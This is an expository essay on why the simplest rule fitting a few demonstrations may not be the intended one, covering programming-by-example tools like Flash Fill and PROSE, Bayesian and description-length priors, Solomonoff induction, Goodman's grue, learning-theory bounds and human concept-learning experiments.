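# When the simplest rule that fits the demonstrations is not the one the demonstrator meant

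## Why do a few examples leave the intended rule open?

Learning from demonstrations means working out a general rule from a few finished cases. A new clerk does this when a colleague hands over two completed forms and a pile of blank ones. Software does it when a spreadsheet user types the result for one row and expects the program to fill in the rest of the column. Computer scientists call this programming by example, and Microsoft built it into Excel as Flash Fill. The examples usually fit many rules that give different results on the next case, so the learner needs another basis for choosing. A common proposal is to take the simplest rule that fits, which raises the question of whether that rule is likely to be the one the demonstrator meant.

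In *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Ellis and Gulwani (2017) imagine a user who wants to put "Dr." before each first name in a column of professors' names. The user types "Dr. Rebecca" next to "Rebecca". PROSE, a Microsoft library for programming by example, then turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". Its program wrote a capital D, the first letter of the name in lower case, a full stop, a space and the name. This rule also fits the user's example because "Rebecca" starts with R.

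PROSE could represent the program the user wanted, but ranked it lower. Its designers had tuned it to penalise programs that contain a lot of fixed text, which tend to be long and to generalise badly, and to favour programs that copy the beginning of the input, because users very often want that. Both preferences are sensible on average, but here they combined to produce nonsense. Ellis and Gulwani also had a model learn its preferences about program structure from data, and it made the same mistake, so hand-tuning was not to blame.

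The pair "Rebecca", "Dr. Rebecca" is a *demonstration*, an example of the task done the way the user wants. The user is the *demonstrator* and PROSE is the *learner*, though a learner can also be a person. A *candidate rule* is any rule that fits every demonstration so far, and the *intended rule* is the one the demonstrator wants the learner to apply to new cases. A task is *underdetermined* when its demonstrations fit several candidate rules that disagree on new cases.

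### How many rules fit

Ellis and Gulwani give another spreadsheet task in which the user wants the year from each line of a list and supplies only the first result. They name four other readings of that one demonstration. When checked by hand, each gives a wrong result in at least one of the next two rows.

| Input | Wanted | First number | Last number | First number after a comma | Always "1993" |
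|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing page numbers, 1993 | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| 64-67, 1995 | 1995 | 64 | 1995 | 1995 | 1993 |
| 1992 (1-27) | 1992 | 1992 | 27 | nothing | 1993 |

By one estimate, the number of distinct programs that fit can reach the order of 10^100 in realistic cases. Even a language with very few operations can leave infinitely many. *FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy language that can only multiply two inputs, *a* and *b*, by whole numbers and do addition. Suppose the demonstration is that *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 give 7. The rule 3*a* + 1 fits, but so does 3*a* + *kb* + 1 for every whole number *k*, because *b* was zero and its multiplier had no effect. On the new case *a* = 2, *b* = 1, these rules give 7, 8, 9 and so on. More generally, Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*,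 note that however many examples a user gives, infinitely many programs reproduce them all and still disagree on other inputs.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face but her own in a photo collection and edits one picture to show how. The edit fits "blur everyone who is not Alice", but it also fits "blur everyone who is not smiling", "blur everyone who is not blonde" and "blur everyone who is not on the far left". In a new photo where Alice frowns beside a smiling stranger, the smile rule would blur Alice and leave the stranger visible, the opposite of what she wanted.

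Human experts also have to guess the intended rule from a few examples. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011), which set out the method behind Flash Fill, recounts an exchange from an Excel help forum in which a user wanted to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from untidy lines of text. The expert first proposed taking the twelve characters after the first closing bracket, which failed on a line with no bracket. The expert then located the code by the first hyphen in the line, which failed on a line containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The third attempt, which searched for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, satisfied the user. Gulwani adds that the expert could have required digits in that pattern, or 865 at the start, and the user might never have seen a difference. These rules differ but give the same result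 on every row of that spreadsheet. Having several rules that fit the examples does harm only when they give different results on cases the learner will actually meet.

### What the demonstrations can and cannot decide

Bayes' rule is the standard way of setting out how a learner should weigh candidate rules. It combines two quantities. The *prior* is how probable the learner takes a rule to be before seeing any demonstrations. The *likelihood* is how probable the demonstrations would be if that rule were the intended one. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given" and ∝ as "is proportional to":

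P(rule | demonstrations) ∝ P(rule) × P(demonstrations | rule)

After the demonstrations, a learner's belief in a rule is proportional to the rule's prior probability times its likelihood. Psychologists use the same formula to model human learners. *Logical word learning*, for example, applies it to how children learn words for relatives.

In the simplest version, which Chan and Cotterell adopt, the likelihood is 1 for a rule that reproduces every demonstration and 0 for a rule that gets any of them wrong. Rules with likelihood 0 are eliminated, and the priors of the remaining rules are scaled up by the same factor so that they again sum to 1. The remaining rules therefore stay in their original order, and the most probable is the one with the highest prior.

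Suppose that PROSE had begun by holding the letter-borrowing rule twice as probable as the intended one. After "Dr. Rebecca" the odds are still two to one. A second demonstration, "Dr. Roberta", would leave them at two to one again, because both rules predict it. "Dr. Oliver" would end the matter at once, since the letter-borrowing rule gives it likelihood 0. What counts is whether a demonstration falls where the candidates disagree, and a demonstrator who cannot see the candidates has no particular reason to choose one that does. (A likelihood can carry more information than this if the learner also models how the demonstrator picks examples.)

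### Counting the length of a rule

A preference for simple rules is one way to supply the prior. To make "simple" precise, a learner needs a *rule language*, which is a set of basic concepts and ways of combining them into rules. The core language in Gulwani's paper has operations for copying part of the input, inserting fixed text and joining pieces, along with loops and conditions. Cognitive scientists build such languages as models of thought. The one in *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* includes *and*, *or*, *if*, *plus*, *count* and *append*. The *description length* of a rule is the length of its shortest statement in a given rule language.

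A made-up language is small enough to do the count by hand. A rule in it is a list of pieces, which the computer writes out one after another. The language has eight words, so picking one takes three bits (2³ = 8). Five of them matter here:

- *Literal* writes the single character that follows it. That character comes from a set of 128 and takes seven more bits, so each literal character costs ten bits in all.
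- *Whole* stands for the entire input.
- *First* keeps only the first character of what follows.
- *Lower* puts what follows into lower case.
- *Stop* ends the rule.

The intended rule is Literal D, Literal r, Literal full stop, Literal space, Whole, Stop. Its four literal characters take 40 bits and the other two words take 6, for a total of 46. The letter-borrowing rule replaces "Literal r" with "Lower First Whole", which is three words at three bits each. Its total is 30 + 9 + 6 = 45 bits, so the wrong rule is one bit shorter than the intended one.

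*Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* gives the standard conversion from a rule's length in bits to its prior probability: 2 to the power of minus the length. Each extra bit halves the prior. The letter-borrowing rule is one bit shorter than the intended one, so it starts out twice as probable, which matches the odds supposed above. A learner that acts on the shortest rule writes "Do. Oliver".

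That result depends on the choice of language. If the vocabulary doubles to sixteen words and the eight new ones are irrelevant to the task, every word takes four bits. The intended rule then takes 52 bits and its rival 53, so the intended rule becomes the shorter one. If the language has only eight words but one of them means "the first letter of the input in lower case", the rival shrinks to 39 bits against the intended rule's 46, which makes the rival 128 times as probable. Without *Lower*, the rival can't be written at all. Gulwani's core language of 2011 has no lower-casing step, so it can't express the "Do. Oliver" program.

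PROSE used a hand-made score instead of counting bits, but its tuning had much the same effect, penalizing fixed text more than first letters. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states that, in general, when the true prior is unknown, description length replaces it with a fixed prior that depends on the code used for the hypotheses. There are still arguments for trusting short rules, and Gulwani appealed to Occam's razor for his own ranking, though he granted that some of its choices were subjective.

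### Two ways of being wrong

A learner may fail because its language cannot express the intended rule. Cambronero and colleagues mention tools with no notion of dates that turn "jan" into "Janember" after being given the example of "nov" becoming "November". Adding "ember" is a reasonable guess for a tool that has only text operations, and it gives the right answer for December. In Bayesian terms, a rule outside the language has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero however many demonstrations the learner receives. The demonstrator can expose the error by giving "January" as the correct output, but the learner still has no general rule for months.

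This failure can go unnoticed because a different rule may fit the examples. Gulwani describes a colleague, Ben Zorn, who wanted to total the visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures". The tool's language had no test for that word, but the tool still gave correct results by keeping addresses with six slashes. In Zorn's data, all the picture pages had six slashes and no other pages did. The rule would have missed a page placed directly in the pictures folder, whose address would have had five. Correct results on the available cases are therefore weak evidence that a learner has the right rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) accounts for this in its tests of AI models on grid puzzles by judging each model's written rule separately from its answer.

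Alternatively, the learner can express the intended rule but ranks another above it, as PROSE did with "Dr. Rebecca". Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, found a similar case with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model that wrote its rules as Python programs. The task was to gather the last entries of several rows into one row. In the demonstration, the second column happened to run 1, 2, 3, 4, and the model's program used it as a position index. The program crashed on a test table where that column ran 2, 4, 6, 8, 9. Python is a general-purpose programming language and can express the intended rule, so the language did not cause the error. One well-chosen demonstration can fix this kind of error, because the intended rule is still among the candidates.

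Making a limited language more expressive tends to make ranking harder. FlashFill++ has more than 40 operators, whereas the original Flash Fill had 3 that worked directly on text, and Cambronero and colleagues report that the larger space of programs complicates the choice among those that fit. But if the language is too narrow, every rule that fits may be very complex, as Gulwani observes. Language models that write ordinary code can express the widest range of rules, so the choice among those that fit depends almost entirely on the prior. Chan and Cotterell used six fairly small open models as priors over Python programs and compared each model's confidence with its success. For every model, the group of programs it favoured most was the right one far less often than its probability implied. They also proved that, under their method of questioning, an exact Bayesian learner ends on a wrong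 group of programs only if that group started with more prior probability than the right one and agreed with every answer the learner received.

### Commit, hedge or ask

When the examples fit more than one rule, a learner has three broad options. One is to commit to the simplest of those rules and act on it. The output will then be wrong wherever that rule and the intended one give different results, and the demonstrator may not notice an error like "Do. Oliver" four hundred rows down.

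A learner can *hedge*, which means choosing an action based on how well it works under several candidate rules instead of settling on one. In the column of names, a hedging learner might fill in only the rows where its candidate rules agree, which are the names beginning with R. It then gives up whatever it would have gained by acting on the intended rule, which here is most of the column.

The software can also ask the demonstrator which rule they meant. *ValiAssist* (2026) notes that some earlier tools ranked the programs that fit, while others had the user resolve the ambiguity through previews and confirmations. Microsoft's documentation for PROSE shows how a developer can do the latter. After a demonstration that takes "Hermansson" from "Greta Hermansson", the software can list its highest-ranked outputs for "Kettil Hansson Smith" so that the user can pick the one they meant. "Hansson",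 "Smith" and "Hansson Smith" would all be reasonable. A *distinguishing question* has different answers under different candidate rules, so the user's answer eliminates some of them. Answering takes time and effort, and Barnaby and colleagues point out that people also make mistakes when a question is laborious, such as marking up a photograph full of faces.

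## Why would the simplest rule be the right one?

Acting on the simplest rule that fits makes sense if simple rules tend to be right. The most ambitious argument that they do goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who in 1964 worked out a prior covering every pattern a computer can generate.

### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's rule language was that of a *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate any other computer when someone gives it the right program. A program is a string of bits, and its weight is again 2 to the power of minus its length, which is also the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. To get the prior probability of an output, the learner adds up the weights of all the programs that produce it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the formula, in which |p| is the length of program p:

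m(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over every program p that outputs x

The length of the shortest of these programs is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, or K(x). Programs close to that length have most of the weight. Once the learner has seen x, the probability that it came from a program at least k bits longer than the shortest is at most a constant times 2^(−k).

Solomonoff's prior gives a positive probability to every pattern that some program can produce, so the learner will not fail for lack of a way to express dates or lower-case letters. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points to a stronger property, dominance. For any rival prior in a very wide class that programs can approximate, Solomonoff's prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it, so the rival's advantage is always limited.

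According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), when a program generates a sequence of yes-or-no answers, a learner with Solomonoff's prior makes at most as many wrong predictions as the sequence has bits of complexity.

In a simplified version of the argument, the learner adds up the weights of the remaining rules that predict "yes", does the same for "no", and predicts the answer with the larger total. Whenever this prediction is wrong, the rules that made it held at least half of the remaining weight, and the learner eliminates them. The weights start with a total of at most 1, so after M mistakes at most 2^(−M) is left. The right rule is never eliminated, and if it is L bits long its weight is 2^(−L), so M cannot exceed L. The learner needs to know only that some rule in the language generates the answers, and the simpler that rule is, the lower the limit on mistakes.

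The cap on mistakes applies to a long series of guesses in which someone reveals the right answer after each one. If a yes-or-no rule were as long as the 46-bit "Dr." rule, a learner could make 46 mistakes without exceeding the cap. The cap therefore gives little assurance to a demonstrator who provides one or two examples and leaves the software to fill in the column.

### What a change of language can do

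Description length depends on the rule language, and there are infinitely many universal machines to choose from. The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently between 1964 and 1966, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x:

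|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs in the other. Putting an interpreter in front of the shortest A program for x turns it into a B program and adds the length of the interpreter, whatever x is. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Changing the machine also moves the cap on mistakes only by a constant.

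A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters to someone predicting a sequence of a million bits, but it can be larger than all the evidence in a handful of demonstrations. Three yes-or-no demonstrations have eight possible patterns of answers, so they supply at most three bits. Even with a very compact 200-bit interpreter, the theorem would allow a change of language to multiply or divide a rule's prior by 2^200. As with "Dr. Roberta", demonstrations that fit both rules don't change the prior odds between them.

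The theorem allows measures of simplicity to vary this much with the choice of programming language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that someone could choose a language to match any measure of simplicity on finite data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that priors based on different languages can assign any given sequence probabilities in any ratio. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) sets out the defenders' reply that all the priors converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. When a demonstrator stops after three examples, there is too little data for the priors to converge.

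One might restrict the choice to "natural" machines, for example those that a reference machine can imitate with a short program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

The problem is worse for a learner that acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose actions. They found that an unlucky or adversarial choice of universal machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and no invariance theorem is known for it. A predictor can learn from its mistakes because it sees the right answer after each guess, but software that fills in a column gets no feedback on rows that nobody checks.

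### Grue and the tax year

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in ordinary language in 1955. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) retells his puzzle with a later date. Every emerald anyone has examined is green. This fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards" equally well. The second rule looks needlessly complicated. Now imagine people who have no words for green and blue, but have "grue", meaning green before that date and blue from then on, and "bleen", meaning the reverse.

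| Rule | In a language with green and blue | In a language with grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds stay green | Always green | Grue before 2030, then bleen |
| Emeralds change colour | Green before 2030, then blue | Always grue |

A different rule is simplest in each language, and each group of speakers can object that the other's basic words implicitly refer to a date.

People use concepts structured like grue in practice. In Britain, the tax year runs from 6 April to 5 April. Suppose an assistant, human or software, watches a self-employed client put three receipts, dated 10 June, 3 September and 20 November 2025, in a folder labelled 2025. The rules "file by calendar year" and "file by the calendar year in which the tax year began" both fit. A receipt from 12 February 2026 goes in the 2026 folder under the first rule and in the 2025 folder under the second.

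Which rule is simpler depends on the language used to describe it. A language with only calendar years has to build the tax year from most of one year plus the start of the next, and a language with only tax years has to build the calendar year from two pieces in the same way. The first language can describe the tax year by giving a start date, but picking one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits. Under a prior based on description length, this makes the calendar rule about 365 times as probable as the tax rule. Adding a word for "tax year" to the language removes nearly all of that gap, even though the three receipts are the same.

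Aaronson replies to Goodman that grue goes "against the grain of the world", and that why green does not is a question about the world, which no analysis of language will settle. He adds that translating a rule from one vocabulary to another usually lengthens it by only a fixed number of bits, except when the languages differ in expressive power, since a rule can be exponentially longer in the weaker one. Those extra bits matter less as learning problems grow larger and more complicated, so he calls grue a "small-n effect". This is reassuring about science, but filing receipts is a very small problem, and there the extra 8.5 bits determine which rule is chosen.

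### A guarantee from random examples

Learning theory offers a way to justify short rules without any prior. In *Occam's razor*, a 1987 paper, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also an efficient method for learning to predict. The core of the result is a count of how many examples are enough. Let ε be the error rate the learner will tolerate on new cases and δ the risk it will accept of doing worse. Suppose the intended rule can be stated in L bits or fewer. Then any rule of at most L bits that fits every example has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of random examples m satisfies:

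m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Aaronson gives the proof for a finite set of rules, and it takes only a few steps:

- Call a rule bad if it is wrong on at least a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a given bad rule gets one random example right is at most 1 − ε.
- The chance that it gets all m independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m.
- There are at most 2^L rules to consider (in a language where, as with the word *Stop* above, no complete rule is the beginning of another). The chance that any bad rule fits everything is therefore at most 2^L × (1 − ε)^m.
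- Requiring this to be no more than δ, and using the fact that (1 − ε)^m is at most exp(−εm), gives the formula.

Take L = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which means rules of up to 20 bits, at most one error in ten and 95 per cent confidence. The top of the fraction is 13.86 + 3.00 = 16.86, and dividing by 0.1 gives 168.6, so 169 examples are enough. Each extra bit of length adds about seven examples. With the same ε and δ, rules as long as the 46-bit "Dr." rule need 349.

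With three examples, the upper limit on the chance of being misled is 2^20 × 0.9³, or about 764,000, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Making the rules shorter does not solve the problem. Even if the learner had chosen a single rule before seeing any examples, a rule that is wrong one time in ten would pass three random tests 73 per cent of the time.

The guarantee also gives no reason to prefer the shortest rule that fits, because it covers every fitting rule of at most L bits. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that simplicity plays only an incidental part in such results, because what matters is how many rules the learner is considering. Short rules get the guarantee because there cannot be many of them. A set of about a million rules, each a thousand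 bits long, would need the same 169 examples if the learner chose the set before seeing the examples. Daniel Herrmann's "Anti-Occam algorithm" (2020) picks from small sets of complicated rules and has a parallel guarantee. A textbook chapter by Kearns and Vazirani, *Occam's Razor*, describes the opposite extreme, a "rule" that stores every example in a table. It always fits the examples it has stored, but no one would expect it to predict new ones.

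The proof assumes that the examples are random and that new cases come from the same source. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a reply to Herrmann, states the results for independent examples without noise. Demonstrators rarely choose examples that way. They start with the top row, or with whatever is on the desk. The client's receipts all date from June to November, when the two filing rules agree. If the next pile dates from January to March, the rules disagree on every receipt in it, and a hundred more autumn receipts would not have helped to tell them apart. Aaronson considers the same-source assumption the theory's most serious drawback. He compares learning under it to preparing for an exam by solving last year's problems.

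Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only a low error rate, and the learner may still have found a rule other than the intended one. For example, a rule that is right on 95 per cent of receipts may be wrong on the ones a tax inspector asks to see.

### The penalty for flexibility

Bayesian reasoning also contains a preference for simplicity that nobody has to put in by hand. It applies to hypotheses with adjustable parts. Suppose the assistant compares "folders follow the calendar year" with a looser hypothesis, "folders follow some twelve-month year with an unknown start day", where each folder takes its name from the year in which its period begins. If all 365 start days are equally probable, the likelihood of the looser hypothesis is an average:

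P(demonstrations | looser hypothesis) = sum over start days of (1/365) × P(demonstrations | start day)

The three receipts belong in the 2025 folder if the period starts on 10 June or earlier. That is true of 161 of the 365 possible start days, so the average likelihood is 161/365, or 0.44. The calendar hypothesis always predicts the correct three folders, so its likelihood is 1 and the evidence favours it by a factor of about 2.3. A learner that considered only the best-fitting start day would have given both hypotheses a likelihood of 1.

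Statisticians call this penalty the *Occam factor*. *It's all in your head* (2026) explains that it comes from averaging over a model's unknown parameters instead of maximising over them. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible results, so less is left for the one that occurs.

A single case that the calendar hypothesis can't explain can outweigh the penalty. If the client files the receipt from 12 February 2026 under 2025, the likelihood of the calendar hypothesis drops to zero. The looser hypothesis still has 118 possible start days, from 13 February to 10 June, so its likelihood is 0.32.

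But the Occam factor doesn't favor either the calendar year or the tax year. Both have a fixed start day, so there is nothing to average over, and both predict the three original receipts perfectly. The choice therefore depends on the prior. *It's all in your head* quotes the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who found that Bayes' theorem generally gives the same answer as Ockham's razor when the simpler model can already accommodate the data, but can give the opposite answer when other information is available. An assistant who knows that the client is preparing a tax return has such information.

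### An argument that does not assume a simple truth

The arguments for simplicity so far depend on either a fortunate choice of language or a large random sample. Sterkenburg's own argument, published in its final form in 2025, is meant to justify Occam's razor without assuming that the truth is simple. He accepts Pearl's point and applies the word "simple" to the whole set of rules a learner is willing to consider.

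His measure is the *VC dimension*, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases on which a set of rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, the rules that answer "yes" to every number between some lower and upper limit can produce all four patterns on two numbers. On three numbers, none of them answers "yes" to the outer two and "no" to the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. The VC dimension doesn't depend on the language in which the rules are written, but it can clash with ordinary ideas of simplicity. A family of sine waves with one adjustable number has infinite VC dimension, because it can fit arbitrarily large sets of points in every pattern.

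A central theorem of learning theory is that a learner can be guaranteed to find nearly the best rule in a set, whatever the source of the examples, if and only if the set has a finite VC dimension. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples the learner needs. Sterkenburg argues that such guarantees are worth wanting and require a simple set, so there is a reason to keep the set as simple as prior knowledge allows.

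But the guarantee is relative to the set of rules, and the best rule in a badly chosen set may be useless. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theory doesn't show which set to choose. Sterkenburg agrees, and bases the choice on what the learner already knows about the problem.

In a sequel under the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) considers learners that work with a series of sets of rules, typically from simple to complex, and accept a somewhat worse fit to stay with a simple set. He borrows the statistician Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy cannot be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid". Preferring simple sets is clever because the learner may gain a lot and risks little. In an example with a hundred nested sets, if the best rule is in the 25th, the margin of error is about half what it would be if the learner searched the largest set directly.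 If the best rule is only in the largest set, the margin is slightly wider. The learner will also probably notice if the simple sets contain no good rule, since the rule it chooses will make many errors on the examples or come from one of the complex sets. It can then choose different sets.

Some of this also applies to a demonstrator's intentions. It supports choosing a limited set of plausible rules before seeing any demonstrations, as the original Flash Fill did with its narrow language. That advice holds whether or not the user's rule is short.

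The reassurance about bad luck does not apply to underdetermined tasks. Sterkenburg's illustrations use samples of 1,000 to 50,000 examples, which are enough to expose a poor set of rules through its errors. In an underdetermined task, the wrong rule also fits every demonstration. If the assistant's set of rules has calendar years but no tax years, the calendar rule will match all three receipts and no error will appear. The claim that the learner risks little is also about the width of a statistical guarantee. The client may lose much more if the assistant misfiles a quarter of the year's receipts. Sterkenburg limits the argument to accurate prediction from a stable source, and an assistant that acts on a guess about someone's wishes needs more than that.

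### A bet about nature or about people

Physicists who prefer simple laws are betting that nature's regularities are short in the language physicists use. If they are wrong, further measurements can show it, and nature stays the same whoever collects the data. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) even proposes a physical measure of complexity, so that the choice of reference machine would no longer be subjective. But a filing system is an artificial source, and the same paper concedes that problems from such sources can't feasibly be solved unless the prior includes information about the domain.

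People's rules are likely to be short, because a demonstrator has to remember and apply the rule and probably has a name for it. But the rule is short in the demonstrator's own language, which includes tax years, academic titles and other conventions that the laws of nature give us no reason to expect. John Norton, a philosopher whose view Sterkenburg discusses, holds that when scientists appeal to simplicity, they are relying on particular background facts. This describes the receipts well, whether or not it is right about physics. The relevant facts there are which concepts people have and which jobs they hand over, and psychologists can study both by experiment.

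Even if the simplest rule is probably the one the demonstrator meant, acting on it may still be a poor decision. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) asks whether choosing one hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions, when a learner could consider all the plausible ones. Even a learner that commits to one rule has to consider who gave the demonstrations. Given the same three receipts, it should lean towards the tax year if they came from an accountant and towards the calendar year if they came from someone sorting holiday souvenirs.

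## When people learn a rule from examples, do they choose the simplest?

The first experiments on this question measured only how hard different rules are to learn. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared rules that divide eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differ in three features with two values each, such as colour (black or white), shape (circle or square) and size (small or large). Every such division belongs to one of six types. People made the fewest errors on type I, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard. They made the most errors on type VI.

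In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman explained this order by the length of the shortest logical formula for each group. A formula's length is the number of times it mentions a feature, so "black" has length one and "black and circular, or white and square" has length four.

| Type | Objects in the group | Feldman's count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
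| I | Black objects | 1 | 1 |
| II | Black circles and white squares | 4 | 4 |
| III | Small black objects and large circles | 6 | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of black, circular and small | 6 | 5 |
| V | Black objects, but with the large white square in place of the large black one | 6 | 6 |
| VI | Objects with exactly one, or all three, of black, circular and small | 10 | 10 |

Feldman then tested 41 types of grouping, with three or four features, on 215 people. They saw drawings of amoebas that differed in their nuclei, with the members of a "species" at the top of the screen and all the other amoebas below. After 10 to 20 seconds the screen cleared, and they had to say whether each amoeba belonged to the species. People made more mistakes when the grouping's formula was longer, and fewer when the smaller of the two groups was labelled as the species. Together the two factors explained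 about half of the variation in accuracy.

The table needs its last column because some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable, so he used approximate methods. Ronaldo Vigo published a correction in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (2006). Feldman's formula for type III, for example, mentions features six times, but "small and black, or large and circular" picks out the same four objects with four mentions. That makes type III's formula as short as type II's, even though people find type II easier, so formula length alone no longer gives the right order of difficulty.

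*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) recovered the order with a Bayesian learner. Its "rational rules" model generates formulas by making random choices in a small grammar. Longer formulas take more choices, so they have lower priors. In the paper's example, a rule with one condition has a prior of about 1.7 in a thousand, and a rule with four conditions on four different features has a prior of about 6 in a hundred million. If the four-condition rule repeats one feature in place of another, its prior is 2.7 times higher, because in this model a feature that has already been used is more likely to be chosen again.

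The model also lets a rule get some examples wrong, with a penalty, and it averages over all the rules instead of picking one. With one setting of the penalty, it predicted error rates of 0, 17, 24, 24, 25 and 48 per cent for the six types, which matches the order of difficulty people show. Type II is easier for the model than type III, although their formulas are equally long, because type II involves only two of the three features and the model favours formulas that reuse features.

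### Why easy to learn does not mean chosen

Feldman's experiment measured how well people remember a grouping, not which rule they would choose. The training screen showed every possible amoeba with its label, and the test used the same amoebas, so there were no new cases on which rival rules could disagree. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* suggests that people may also infer the simplest category that fits the examples, but its main evidence is again that complex concepts are harder to learn. Someone who finds short rules easier to memorise might still prefer a familiar or more specific rule when several fit.

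Other experiments do include new cases. In one that Goodman and colleagues used to test their model, people learned labels for nine objects with four features, then judged seven new ones. Two one-feature rules each label seven of the nine correctly, and a rule with four conditions labels all nine correctly. The model's predictions closely matched people's average judgements. But many rules fit such a set more or less well, and we can't tell from an average which one any given person had in mind. Goodman and colleagues favour the idea that each person ends up with one rule or a few, drawn in proportion to their probability. If so, the simplest rule would be the most common choice, but many people would still choose another.

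### Two rules on the same examples

Observing a choice directly requires examples that fit two known rules, followed by cases on which those rules differ. *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* (Abriola, Tano and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment with 100 people recruited online. Participants saw boxes of six symbols. Each symbol came from a pair, such as A or B, or a plus sign or a cross, so there were 64 possible boxes. Boxes that belonged to the group had a green border, and those that did not had a red one.

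For each of six rounds, the researchers picked two rules about different symbols. They gave green borders to boxes that satisfied both rules and red borders to boxes that satisfied neither, and they held back the boxes on which the rules disagreed. In the first round, one rule might be "has an up arrow and a question mark" and the other "has a circle or a plus sign". Twelve boxes satisfied both rules, twelve satisfied neither, and the rules disagreed on the other 40. The researchers proved that any rule that fits the bordered boxes must use all the features of at least one of the two chosen rules, so no unrelated third rule could fit.

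Participants next had to sort the same boxes without the borders, and could go on only when they made no mistakes. They then judged some of the disputed boxes, without being told whether they were right. The boxes a person accepted showed which rule that person had learned.

In three of the rounds, a short rule competed with a long one. Abriola and colleagues measured length by counting each mention of a symbol and each "and" or "or", so "this and that" has length 3. The long rule had length 15. It required a box to have at least one of three symbols and, if it had the first, to have both of the others or neither. Of the 300 responses in these rounds, 280 followed the short rule, 2 followed the long one, and 18 fitted neither.

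Nearly everyone chose the short rule, but the other rule was much longer, and Abriola and colleagues left smaller differences in length to later work. They had expected the result, because they used the long rule to steer people towards the short one in other parts of the study. People may choose the short rule because they weigh both and prefer it, or because they try combinations of two symbols first and stop when they find one that works.

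In the first round, both rules had length 3, so neither was simpler by that measure. 77 people followed the "and" rule, 11 followed the "or" rule and 12 followed neither. However, nine people explained their answers in terms of the red boxes. The opposite of an "and" rule is an "or" rule, so some of the 77 may have been thinking in terms of "or". If all nine were, the count would still be 68 to 20.

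Feldman's measure and the one Abriola and colleagues used both treat "and" and "or" as equally complex. Feldman attributed the advantage of "and" to the size of the group, since two features that must occur together pick out one combination in four, while "or" picks out three in four. If people choose rules in proportion to their priors, odds of 7 to 1 correspond to a difference of 2.8 bits, so a rule language that matched these participants would need almost three more bits for an "or" than for an "and". Part of the advantage may come instead from what people assume about how someone picked the green boxes.

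### Going back to familiar features

The last two rounds tested whether people reuse features that have worked for them. In round five, the short rule used one pair of symbols, and the alternative was long so that most people would find the short one. In round six, two "and" rules of the same length fitted the boxes, one using the pair from round five and the other using a new pair. The final test could also identify people whose rule mixed the two pairs.

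Participants scored 1 if they used only the old pair, 0 if they used only the fresh pair, and something in between if they used a mixture. Choosing at random among the seven possible combinations would give an average of 0.5. Abriola and colleagues excluded 11 people whose answers in round five or six followed no clear rule, and the remaining 89 averaged 0.68. The group that had already seen the same features work in two consecutive rounds averaged 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the others.

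People did not always stick with the symbols they had used before. Of the 77 people who chose "and" in round one, 64 chose it again in round two, even though that meant using different symbols. Only 7 kept their symbols and switched to "or". It is also unclear whether reuse speeds up learning, because the group that could reuse its features was faster only after the researchers dropped five extreme cases.

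Several people in round six required all four symbols, a rule of length 7 when 3 would have been enough. All four green boxes in that round had those four symbols, so a person who listed what the boxes shared would arrive at this rule. The rule also accepts a box only if both of the shorter rules accept it. We can't tell from the answers alone whether these people believed in the long rule or were hedging between the two short ones.

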